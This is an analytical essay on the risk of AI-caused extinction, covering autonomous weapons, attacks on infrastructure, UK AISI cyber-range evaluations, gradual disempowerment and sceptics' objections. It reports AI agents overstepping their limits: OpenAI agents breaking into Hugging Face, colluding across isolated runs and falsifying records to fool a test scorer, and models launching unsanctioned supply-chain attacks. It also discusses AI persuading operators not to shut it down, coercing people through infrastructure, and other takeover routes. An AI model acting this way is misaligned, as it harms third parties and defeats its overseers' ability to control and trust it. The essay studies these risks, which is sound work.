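Governments are spending heavily on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon set up its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with $225 million. For the 2027 fiscal year it requested about $54 billion for the group, 240 times as much, though this funding has not yet been approved. CSIS sees software as the main difficulty. Ukraine's Delta system combines data from drones, satellites and acoustic sensors, and the American services have nothing as unified.

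CSIS wants the United States to build one system that could direct drones from every service and manufacturer. There are good military reasons for this, but a plotter or misaligned AI that captured the system could take control of all those drones at once. That would be harder if the drones used dozens of incompatible programs.

### Hands, parts and repairs

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, doubts that today's humanoid robots will become much more dexterous. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, a September 2025 essay, he criticises companies that train robots on videos of people doing chores, because people handle objects largely by touch, which video does not record. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and Brooks describes an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long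 to light a match. Language models learned from an enormous stock of existing text, but there is no comparable stock of recorded touch.

Brooks also argues that full-sized walking robots are dangerous to be near, because they use a lot of energy to keep their balance and release it when they fall. His company sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he competes with the firms he criticises, but his point about missing data does not depend on his motives.

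Brooks's argument bears much more on whether machines could do human work than on whether they could kill. A drone can carry a bomb without dexterous hands, and the risk of robots falling on people would not deter an AI that did not care about people. Even for human work, someone could collect the missing touch data with sensor gloves, or design factories that need less dexterity, as carmakers have done for decades. Brooks gives a strong reason to doubt that capable robot workers will arrive within a couple of years, but a weaker reason to doubt that they ever will.

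Robots would also need spare parts. A single machine for printing the most advanced chips has around 100,000 parts, and its Dutch maker depends on thousands of suppliers. An AI that killed everyone before it had automated this whole network would have to run on the chips it already had. Chips last for years, so it might have time to finish automating the network with its existing robots, but it would be taking a huge risk that something important would break first.

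### Paying people instead

An AI without capable robots might use people instead. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that a superintelligence could persuade its operators to leave it switched on, or steal secrets to bargain with. They also repeat researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it could send copies of its code to governments with little to lose and promise them world domination.

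Parts of this are already plausible. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Hackenburg and others, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, whose title states its finding. "AI 2027" argues that its story would still make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as an ordinary corporate lobbyist, because it offers useful advice to people who already want to believe it. Most of the workers in the special economic zones do not need to be deceived about their daily tasks, because they are building factories for good pay.

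This is a convincing answer to the claim that an AI without a body is harmless, but it is a weaker argument that AI could cause extinction. Hired workers can build robots and guard data centres, but they will stop if they discover that the plan is to kill them, and an AI that kills them loses their labour. Paying people therefore only postpones an AI's need for machines. In the meantime, its workers can strike, as workers did against Kapp.

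### Rules for autonomous weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under a convention on inhumane weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. A year later the United States joined the opponents of a similar resolution. The UN Secretary-General had asked for a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The Geneva group was due to report to a review conference in November 2026, but its mandate left open whether any text it produced should be binding.

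National rules are loose as well. Ukraine has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The US directive on autonomous weapons defines them but does not ban them. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS argues that the new version should also cover software that picks targets for other weapons, because the decision to kill is increasingly made there.

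A ban on autonomous weapons would be difficult to enforce. A drone with automated guidance for its final approach already has a camera, a processor and software that recognises vehicles, and an update to that software could let it choose its own targets without changing its appearance. Inspectors could more easily check what is visible from outside, such as how many long-range drones a country keeps. A misaligned AI would not obey a treaty, but it would have fewer machines to take over if governments had obeyed it.

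### Obedient machines in present wars

Some critics think the attention to rogue AI is misplaced, because AI under human control is already being used to kill people. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* gives the example of Lavender, a tool that the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described it in +972 Magazine in April 2024, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Lavender rated how likely people were to be militants and at one point had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. Another system, "Where's Daddy?", alerted the army when a marked man entered his family's home. The army then often bombed the home at night, with his family inside.

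Abraham's sources told him that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. On a list of 37,000, that would be 3,700 people marked by mistake. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants and called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence.

A person approved each of Lavender's targets and another dropped the bomb, so it was not an autonomous weapon. But at 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Human approval at that speed is a very weak safeguard. People sometimes refuse orders, as in Moscow in 1991, but they often comply, as these officers did. Keeping people in an army is therefore not a reliable way to prevent atrocities.

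The Nation also quotes the writer Richard Seymour, who argues that any technology embodies only human purposes. If he were right, loss of control would be impossible, and the only danger would be misuse. The OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face when nobody at OpenAI had asked or wanted them to, which is a reason to think he is wrong. His argument doesn't rule out an AI-enabled coup, because in a coup the machines would be doing what someone wanted.

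The reporting on Lavender is therefore a reason to give the extinction argument lower priority, but hardly a reason to think it false. A government with limited time could reasonably deal with a tool that may have helped to kill thousands of people before it deals with a robot economy that nobody has built. The Nation grants that the researchers' fears are not mere fearmongering, and it wants AI companies nationalised and an international system to stop the technology from spreading. If anything, Lavender makes the extinction argument more believable at one step. The scenario in "AI 2027" depends on generals letting AI take over decisions about killing because they fear an enemy and are short of time, and by Abraham's account the Israeli army had already gone a good part of the way towards this.

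## Power grids, networks and other infrastructure

An AI system without an army could still reach the services that keep people alive, because computers already control much of the world's electricity, water and transport. People often conflate two different fears about this. One is an attack, in which an AI system, or a person using one, breaks into a power grid or a water company and damages it. This would be obvious within hours, and nearly everyone would want to stop it. The other is dependence, in which people let AI run these services because it runs them well, until they can no longer take them back. This might take decades, and most people would welcome every step. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats cyber offence and gradual loss of control as separate risks.

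### Attacks with physical effects

To black out a city, an attacker has to get into an electricity company's office network and cross from there to the industrial controllers, the small computers that open circuit breakers and valves. The attacker then has to learn how that grid works and send commands that cut the supply. To kill very many people, the attacker would also have to stop engineers from restoring power for weeks, in many regions at once.

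Human hackers have carried out every step of an attack on infrastructure up to the cut in supply. At Iran's Natanz plant, the Stuxnet worm changed the speed of the plant's uranium centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. It probably wrecked about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges, and Iran replaced them within months.

On 23 December 2015 hackers took over the controls of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and cut off about 225,000 customers. Engineers drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. The hackers had also ruined some of the remote-control equipment, so the companies ran parts of the grid manually for months. A year later, malware that could operate breakers by itself cut about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity for about an hour. The security company Dragos later concluded that the hackers had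 also tried, and failed, to disable protective devices so that switching the power back on would damage the equipment.

The 2015 hackers prepared for more than six months and cut their victims' power for six hours at most. AI could shorten the preparation and let the same people attack more targets, but it would not by itself make the damage last longer.

Attackers have begun to use AI against this kind of equipment. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, describes a wave of attacks on utilities that summer. Snyder, in *Time To Get Prepared?*, reports that five US agencies warned on 19 August of hackers using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers, which run machinery in power, water and food plants. Hackers linked to Iran had been attacking exposed controllers since at least April. In some cases they altered the controllers' files and what operators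 saw on their displays. Snyder, who doesn't tend to downplay the danger, mentions no widespread outages.

### Tests on simulated networks

The best public evidence of what AI systems can do without human help comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over. In "The Last Ones", the model starts with access to a small company's network and must complete 32 steps to control all of it, which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. In "Cooling Tower", the model must complete a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on these two ranges. The models got further when the researchers let them use more computing power, with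 no sign of levelling off.

No model completed either range until April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took over the whole company network in 3 of 10 attempts. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it averaged 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model. It failed at Cooling Tower because it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial controllers. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 had first completed The Last Ones twice in ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and now completed it three times.

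AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to get through. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two models had.

| Reported | Model | Range | Successful attempts |
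|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
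| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts for the two Astra models, which leave out one run that an infrastructure fault cut short. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

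AISI also estimates models' time horizons, here meaning the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which means nearly tripling in a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which means a nearly sixfold rise in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI could not tell whether they had started a faster one, because they solved almost all of its longest tasks, and only six of those tasks would take an expert eight hours or more.

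Models that anyone can download soon gain such abilities too. On AISI's tests, the recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An attempt at one of its ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. A developer's safeguards may therefore delay misuse by only a few months, though AISI warns that open models might take longer to match the latest jumps in ability.

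### A network with nobody defending it

People at a real company respond to an intruder by disconnecting infected computers, changing passwords and calling in specialists, so setting off an alarm may end the attack. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no defenders or defensive software, and setting off alarms had no consequences for a model. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but no security team. A mistake in its set-up also let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into, and AISI had turned off both the models' safeguards and a Windows feature that protects passwords.

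Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, and is no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. Real companies have old machines they have forgotten about and employees who open malicious emails, and many have no capable security team. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

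A more important gap for the extinction argument is that the models in Zero Energy had to recover an administrator's password data, not stop a turbine. The evidence about machinery consists mainly of three successes on a small simulated plant, although *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports further supporting research. Sceptics also note that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many cyber tests and that its release brought no catastrophe, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* recounts. This counts against anyone who expected disaster within weeks, but released models carry safeguards that the tested ones lacked.

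### Agents that left their tests

AI agents have also entered real systems without permission. The largest known case is the break-in at Hugging Face. AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One* reports that OpenAI's agents used Hugging Face users' passwords to compromise parts of the company's production systems between 11 and 13 July, and that OpenAI did not notice until 19 July. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, estimated that about 700 agents took part. They also found that 1,206 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

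At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. During a routine AISI cyber test, agents also took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". All these incidents harmed the security of computers and the people who relied on them, but no power station or water supply failed.

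Such a case is more worrying if the system had a plan of its own than if the test was badly built. Suppose a test tells a model to break into a network, and the engineers have mistakenly connected the test to the internet. If the model attacks a real company, it may simply be following its instructions against the wrong target. Better engineering would have prevented the harm, and the case is little evidence of what the model would do elsewhere. A system with a plan of its own would pursue something nobody had asked for, such as staying switched on, and would keep pursuing it after the task was over.

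The Hugging Face case falls somewhere between the two. Weak isolation made it possible, but nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face or to organise themselves. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. If so, OpenAI gave them the goal of doing well on a test, and they came up with the attack as a way to achieve it. Some falsified records, but to fool the scorer rather than people. Others deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the group, which is hard to reconcile with a drive to survive. All this is mildly reassuring about the agents' aims but not at all about containment, since OpenAI noticed the attack six days after it had ended.

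Misconfiguration cannot explain all such behaviour. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI's follow-up to its own incident, examines why Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, one that reaches its victims through software they trust. In September AISI also reported that GPT-6 Astra made such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for GPT-6 Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off. The targets were outside the scope of the task, so the model was not just following an order that specified the wrong network. This is evidence that a more capable model can be more likely to overstep its instructions, though it was still pursuing a task that people had set.

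### Blackouts and the number of dead

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, has estimated that a cyberattack on one region of the American grid could cut off power to 100 million people for a week and cost $100 billion. According to Snyder, who cites the estimate, GovAI considers smaller attacks more likely, and the grid's division into regions makes a single nationwide blackout improbable. Some of the people affected would die, especially in winter, but nearly all would survive.

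Hurricane Maria wrecked Puerto Rico's power grid in September 2017, and the last homes got their electricity back about 11 months later. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths in about the first five months, or roughly one for every 1,100 people on the island. The storm itself caused some of these deaths, but Puerto Rico also received food, fuel and engineers from outside, which nobody could have sent if every country had lost power together.

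A much grimmer claim, often made about the American grid, is that 90% of the population would die within a year of losing it. The figure goes back to a 2008 congressional hearing, where a congressman took it from a novel and the chairman of a government commission agreed that it was in the right range. Nobody has tested it. Even if it were right, more than 30 million Americans would survive.

A permanent, worldwide loss of electricity would probably be a global catastrophe, because cities depend on pumps, refrigeration and lorries, and farms depend on factory-made fertiliser. It would still leave the roughly 700 million people who already live without electricity, many of whom grow their own food. The power would also have to stay off while millions of engineers tried to restore it. Russian missiles and drones have destroyed far more of Ukraine's power supply since 2022 than hackers ever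 did, and Ukrainians have kept repairing it.

Many security specialists therefore think talk of extinction distracts from attacks that are already happening. Antena 3's *Atacurile cibernetice cu inteligență artificială au început deja*, a Romanian report on a Financial Times article, cites Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, as saying the danger is less serious than people like to imagine but worse than most of them realise. He is referring to states and criminals who use AI against hospitals, power stations and water systems. In Britain, an AI-powered hack disabled some of the Department for Work and Pensions' online services for days.

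### Handing over the controls

Infrastructure can also fail without an attacker. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, Microsoft, several banks, the US aviation authority and the National Security Agency all suffered outages. Skinner's *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (2026) reports that American officials found no evidence that the outages were connected or malicious. The Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn't Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* traces some of them to faulty equipment and argues that others happened because organisations were rushing to install security patches for flaws that AI had discovered.

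In Tom's Guide's *Bill Gates warned everyone that AI could cause a billion deaths*, AI and cybersecurity consultant David Linthicum says he thinks AI could kill that many people only if it controlled something like infrastructure or weapons and could act without human intervention. He considers it highly unlikely that people would make the many bad decisions needed for that to happen. According to the argument from dependence, however, each of those decisions could seem like a good one.

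A grid operator might begin by letting AI forecast demand. The forecasts improve, so the operator lets the system recommend which power stations to run, and later lets it give the orders itself, subject to a person's approval. Approval takes time and almost never changes anything, so the operator drops it. The engineers who could run the grid by hand retire, and nobody trains replacements. By then, switching the system off would cause a blackout. Ukraine restored power within hours of the 2015 cyberattack on its grid because its engineers still knew how to work without the computers.

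So far, the operator has lost a skill but still owns a grid that serves people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how things could get worse even if no AI system ever sets out to take power. Governments and companies have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI does the work and generates the tax revenue, they need people less and have less reason to serve them. Those that hold back from using AI lose to their competitors. People could try to use the state to restrain companies, but the state would also depend on AI and might listen to the companies that supply it. The paper concludes that humanity could lose its influence irreversibly, which would be an existential catastrophe.

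Much depends on whether institutions neglect people they don't need. Governments that live on oil revenue rather than taxes are often autocratic, which supports the idea that they do. Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil, is a counterexample, and most rich countries look after pensioners who no longer work. But pensioners can vote, and they have working relatives who expect to grow old. Nobody knows how well these protections would hold if almost no one's work were needed.

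The usual reply is that AI depends on people more than they depend on it. Besides the chips and repairs discussed earlier, its data centres need electricity from power stations that people operate, and large transformers that can take years to replace. This is a strong argument against a sudden attack, because an AI that blacked out the world would also cut off its own power, and a data centre's backup generators usually have fuel for only a few days.

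AI's need for people to keep the power on is a much weaker protection against gradual disempowerment, in which people keep the power stations running because someone pays them to. They could stop, but they would have to act together, and stopping would also shut down the hospitals, banks and water systems that had come to rely on AI. Linthicum similarly argues that kill switches help only if people know when to use them, can reach them and use them before the damage is done. The protection would also weaken as robots learned to do the repairs. People would therefore have to take back control while AI still needed them, when it might seem to be serving them well. Keeping some engineers in practice at running the grid by hand would make this easier, but a company under pressure from competitors would be tempted to save the money.

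### Infrastructure as a means to something else

An AI that meant to kill everyone would gain more from controlling infrastructure than from wrecking it. If it released a pathogen, it could use control of communications to keep warnings from communities that would otherwise isolate themselves, and it could interrupt vaccine production. A general blackout would help the AI less, because it would also ground the aircraft that carry infected passengers. An AI with a robot army would need to keep factories and the electricity supply intact. In a nuclear crisis, a failure of communications might look like the start of an attack.

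An AI could also use its control of infrastructure to coerce people. If it had shown it could turn off a city's water, it might get a government to hand over money, laboratories or weapons, much as the raid on Rotterdam got the Dutch to surrender. The threat would work only as long as engineers could not restore the supply by hand. An AI that had broken in from outside would have to fight them for control, but if it had already run the water system for twenty years, there might be nobody left who knew how to operate it manually.

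## The objection that the scenarios are science fiction

Critics who call scenarios of AI-caused extinction science fiction can mean several things. Some object that the ideas come from novels and films, or that everything in the scenarios goes as smoothly as it does on screen. Others object that nobody has yet observed what the scenarios require, such as an AI running a city's water supply for twenty years or a drone hunting survivors from valley to valley, or that too many uncertain things would have to happen in turn. Still others think the stories serve the companies that tell them, or distract people from harm that AI is already doing.

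Even if they were correct, not all of these objections would refute the claim that AI could end humanity. Proof that a necessary step can't happen would refute it, but evidence about where a story came from or who profits from it would at most be a good reason to trust the storyteller less.

### Ideas that came from fiction

The simplest version of the objection is that the idea of AI exterminating humanity comes from fiction, and ideas from fiction deserve little belief. Grba (2025) argues along these lines in *Insidious Imaginaries*. He says that writers such as Arthur C. Clarke and Isaac Asimov inspired generations of engineers, and he grants that their stories can supply metaphors for thought experiments. But he doesn't think they can give valid forecasts, because they are drama for a popular audience. In the CSIS essay *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis traces the fear of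 AI partly to films made after 1945, such as *On the Beach* and *Godzilla*, in which uncontrolled science puts humanity at risk.

Lewis regards nuclear weapons as the only technology that has ever posed an existential threat, yet they too appeared first in a novel, H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free* (1914). The physicist Leo Szilard read the book in 1932, thought of the nuclear chain reaction a year later, and wanted to keep his patent secret because Wells had shown him what such a reaction could lead to. Wells got the details badly wrong, since his bombs went on exploding for weeks, but dismissing the whole idea because it came from a novel would have been a worse mistake.

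Some critics argue that because extinction scenarios come from fiction, people should work on AI's present harms instead. A forum post, *Current AI harms are also sci-fi*, points out that those harms also appeared in fiction before they happened. In a 1958 story by Damon Knight, a man wins an art competition with a machine's drawing, and in 2022 an AI-generated image won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. In an Asimov story, also from 1958, the authorities confine a man because a computer has predicted a murder, long before police forces bought software to predict crime.

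A list of successful predictions proves little by itself, because fiction is also full of teleportation and faster-than-light travel. One commenter on the post thinks critics usually mean that people have so far found the events they call science fiction only in stories, and that those who expect them soon have probably relied on fiction as a guide. On this reading, the objection is about the evidence for the events and seldom about whether they could happen.

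Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction from AI, made a similar point about fiction in a 2007 essay. Writers choose events because they make a good story, so *The Terminator* isn't evidence for or against machines rising against us. Films can also mislead people into dismissing the risk, by giving the humans a fair fight and a hero, or by making anything that resembles the plot seem silly. Tracing the claim to fiction can therefore remove a bad reason for believing it, but can't show that it is false.

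Grba also objects to the content of Bostrom's argument, seeing no reason why software with a fixed goal would come up with the idea of domination and make it its ultimate purpose. Bostrom's argument doesn't require this, because in the paper clip example control over people is only a means of making more paper clips. A better objection, unrelated to fiction, is Grace's doubt about whether real systems will pursue any goal so relentlessly.

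### Inventions in films and in life

In *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, published in Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee compares AI scenarios with film conventions. He opens with *The Imitation Game*, in which Alan Turing realises in a bar that German messages may repeat common phrases, and races back to his codebreaking machine. In reality, Turing designed the machine around such phrases from the start, Polish mathematicians had been breaking the same cipher since 1932, and Britain needed more than 200 of the machines by the end of the war.

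The argument is that the scenarios are too quick and easy, because the AI in a typical one succeeds as easily as an inventor in a film, whereas real inventions take years of work by many people and often fail.

The objection is fair for the physical steps. Robot production in "AI 2027" grows far faster than American aircraft production did in the Second World War, and most of the viruses that AI designed to infect bacteria failed. But software can advance faster than experts expect, because a program can easily retry a task thousands of times. AISI, for example, did not expect the two Astra models to get through its hardest simulated network.

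A reader of Understanding AI replies in a comment that self-improvement will become the main driver of progress only once AI has automated the last few human bottlenecks. If so, progress would look slow and laborious until shortly before that point. This makes the prediction hard to test in advance, though researchers could track which parts of AI development still need people.

In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark rejects another film convention, the machine that becomes conscious and turns on its makers. He argues that the danger is a machine that has become very competent, and that it need not be evil or conscious.

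If Lee is right, an AI catastrophe would take longer than the stories suggest and would probably follow some failed attempts, which might serve as warnings. That would be a reason to doubt scenarios that set an early date or in which the plan works the first time. But some accounts of how humanity could lose control involve no sudden invention. In gradual disempowerment, humanity would lose control through decades of slow work.

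### What nobody has observed

Critics who focus on evidence argue that the claim that AI could end humanity deserves little weight, because extinction would first require events that nobody has observed. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, compares attending a conference on advanced AI to attending a service for someone else's faith, because he meets so much "unshakable belief in imagined threats".

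El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, makes the case in more detail. He takes the classic argument from Good and Bostrom, in which an intelligence explosion produces a superintelligence with lethal goals, looks for each step in the record of 2023 to 2025, and finds none of them. His paper is dated 30 November 2025, so the events of the following year were a test of it.

| El Louadi's finding in 2025 | What happened in 2026 |
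|---|---|
| No AI sustains its own improvement, and people originate every major advance | OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement, a first for the company. Nobody has published a case of an AI that keeps improving itself without people |
| No AI shows autonomous strategic awareness | Hundreds of OpenAI agents organised an attack that nobody had asked for, apparently to do well on a test |
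| Catastrophic failures become rarer every year, and no misalignment is lethal and beyond correction | GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task more often than an earlier model did in AISI's simulations. No known deaths resulted from misaligned AI |

Nothing that happened during the year amounts to an intelligence explosion or a lethal AI that nobody could stop, so his findings still hold in their strict form. But milder versions of what he looked for have appeared, and the AISI result goes against his claim that standard techniques make models steadily safer.

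His evidence against self-improvement is also weaker than it looks. One of his graphs shows AI progress as a smooth line with no sign of acceleration, but he used an established formula to calculate how much models should have improved, given the growth in computing power used to train them, and did not measure their actual progress. The line would have been just as smooth even if some models had started to improve themselves.

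Another graph shows research spending rising from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. El Louadi reads this as diminishing returns. But scores cannot exceed 100%, and the best models were already near 90%, so they could not have gained another 16 points.

El Louadi also stresses that sixty years have passed since Good described the intelligence explosion. But nobody has yet built the machine that Good's theory starts from, and without it neither supporters nor sceptics of the theory would have expected an explosion. The delay is stronger evidence that the machine is hard to build than that no explosion would follow if someone built it.

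Even if El Louadi is right about every link, his argument covers only loss of control. A group that uses AI to help design a pathogen doesn't need a machine that improves itself or has its own goals.

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, argues in a 2025 paper in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* that AI always works towards a goal people have given it, according to a summary from the university. When AI seems to disobey, he argues, its instructions were inconsistent and programmers can correct them. In a boat-racing game he studied, an AI went round in circles because that scored more points than winning. He also argues that a data centre can't maintain itself or act in the world without people, and that physics limits how powerful a computer can be.

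If people could always correct such faults in time, Mueller would have refuted the loss-of-control argument. The boat is a small example of what the argument's defenders fear, since the paper clip machine has the same kind of fault and much more power. Mueller and the defenders largely agree about how AI goes wrong, but disagree about whether someone will notice a fault and be able to fix it. OpenAI contained the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which supports Mueller, but it did so only after the attack was over.

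Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed the academic literature on AI and existential risk. They searched two large journal databases in September 2024, found 188 separate publications and narrowed them down to 81 papers. Many assumed that AI would become conscious or self-aware, and many gave probabilities for vaguely defined events. Almost none considered the chips, money and politics that AI depends on. The reviewers concluded that the scenarios are speculative "wishful worries" more than plausible futures that policymakers should prioritise.

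This is a good reason to distrust much of that literature, but it is weaker evidence against the claim itself, because people can argue badly for something true. The review also excluded reports, essays and government tests, where much of the debate takes place. Karnofsky's essay, RAND's study and "AI 2027" discuss at least some of the material constraints that the reviewers found missing from the journals.

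### One "if" after another

In 2007 the philosopher Alfred Nordmann complained that writers on the ethics of nanotechnology began with a mere possibility and then discussed its consequences as though it were certain. A writer on AI might say that if systems learn to improve themselves, they could soon surpass us, and then drop the "if" and ask how we should control the superintelligence. Bareis and colleagues quote Nordmann's name for this, a "radical foreshortening of the conditional", and think it also describes much of the writing on AI.

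Another philosopher, Rebecca Roache, replied in 2008 that people can't decide which futures to aim for or prevent unless they think about some that may never happen. Her reply is compatible with Nordmann's complaint. A homeowner can plan for a fire without believing that the house will burn down, but should take into account that it probably won't when deciding how much to spend on sprinklers.

A related objection, made in a Scientific American column, is that every doomsday scenario needs a long sequence of "ifs" and that a failure at any point would prevent the disaster. The column quotes the engineer Alan Winfield, who listed the steps in 2014: people build an AI equal to a human, the AI comes to understand how it works, it makes itself superintelligent, it starts to consume resources, and nobody manages to shut it down.

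The number of steps matters less than how likely each one is. If each of Winfield's five steps has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 3%, but at 90% each it is about 59%. A critic can also make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into enough steps.

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the scientist Gary Marcus applies the objection to a particular story. He calls "AI 2027" masterful as a vivid exercise but "dead on arrival" as scientific analysis, because each passage seems to him less likely than the last to happen by the stated date, and its writers don't seriously compare it with alternatives. He is right that every added detail makes a story less probable. But the claim that AI could end humanity doesn't depend on details such as American and Chinese systems agreeing on a joint successor in 2029, so it could be true even if nearly every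 detail of "AI 2027" is wrong.

Defenders may answer that there are several routes and only one has to succeed. Four independent routes at 3% each would give about an 11% chance that at least one succeeds. But the routes are not independent. If AI systems never become capable enough to escape human control, for example, none of the loss-of-control routes can succeed, whether they involve drones or viruses.

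Each "if" may also give people a chance to intervene. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, call these chances checkpoints. They argue that a superintelligence would need people to supply its chips and energy, so it would try to preserve us until machines could run the whole economy. Reaching that point would take a long time, they say, and people could stop at every major step. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, made the point more bluntly in 2016, when he asked whether people wouldn't notice that an AI was trying to exterminate them, and then turn off the computers.

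Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, think the most promising checkpoint comes before anyone builds a superintelligence. But to use it, people would have to recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it, and they point out that no leading laboratory joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. They expect the later checkpoints to fail because a superintelligence would copy itself, hack into weapons systems and prepare for any attempt to shut it down. Their argument about the later checkpoints is weaker, because it relies mostly on defining a superintelligence as better than people at nearly everything.

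The loss-of-control claim fails if any step it requires is impossible, or if any one checkpoint can be relied on to stop the process. Many unreliable checkpoints only make extinction less likely, and they reduce the risk by less if they would all fail for the same reason, such as a race in which no company dares to stop.

### Who gains from the story

Some critics explain the scenarios by who benefits from them. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity company SentinelOne, told the Associated Press that the arguments are "sci-fi" and appeal to AI laboratories because they help recruit certain kinds of people. He also sits on an OpenAI council that advises on risk, according to ABC News. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, has accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulations that favour established companies. The Nation also cites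 Richard Seymour, who is on the opposite side of politics and thinks that treating machines as agents hides the people whose purposes they serve. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that companies make AI's supposed power to transform society central to their pitch to investors.

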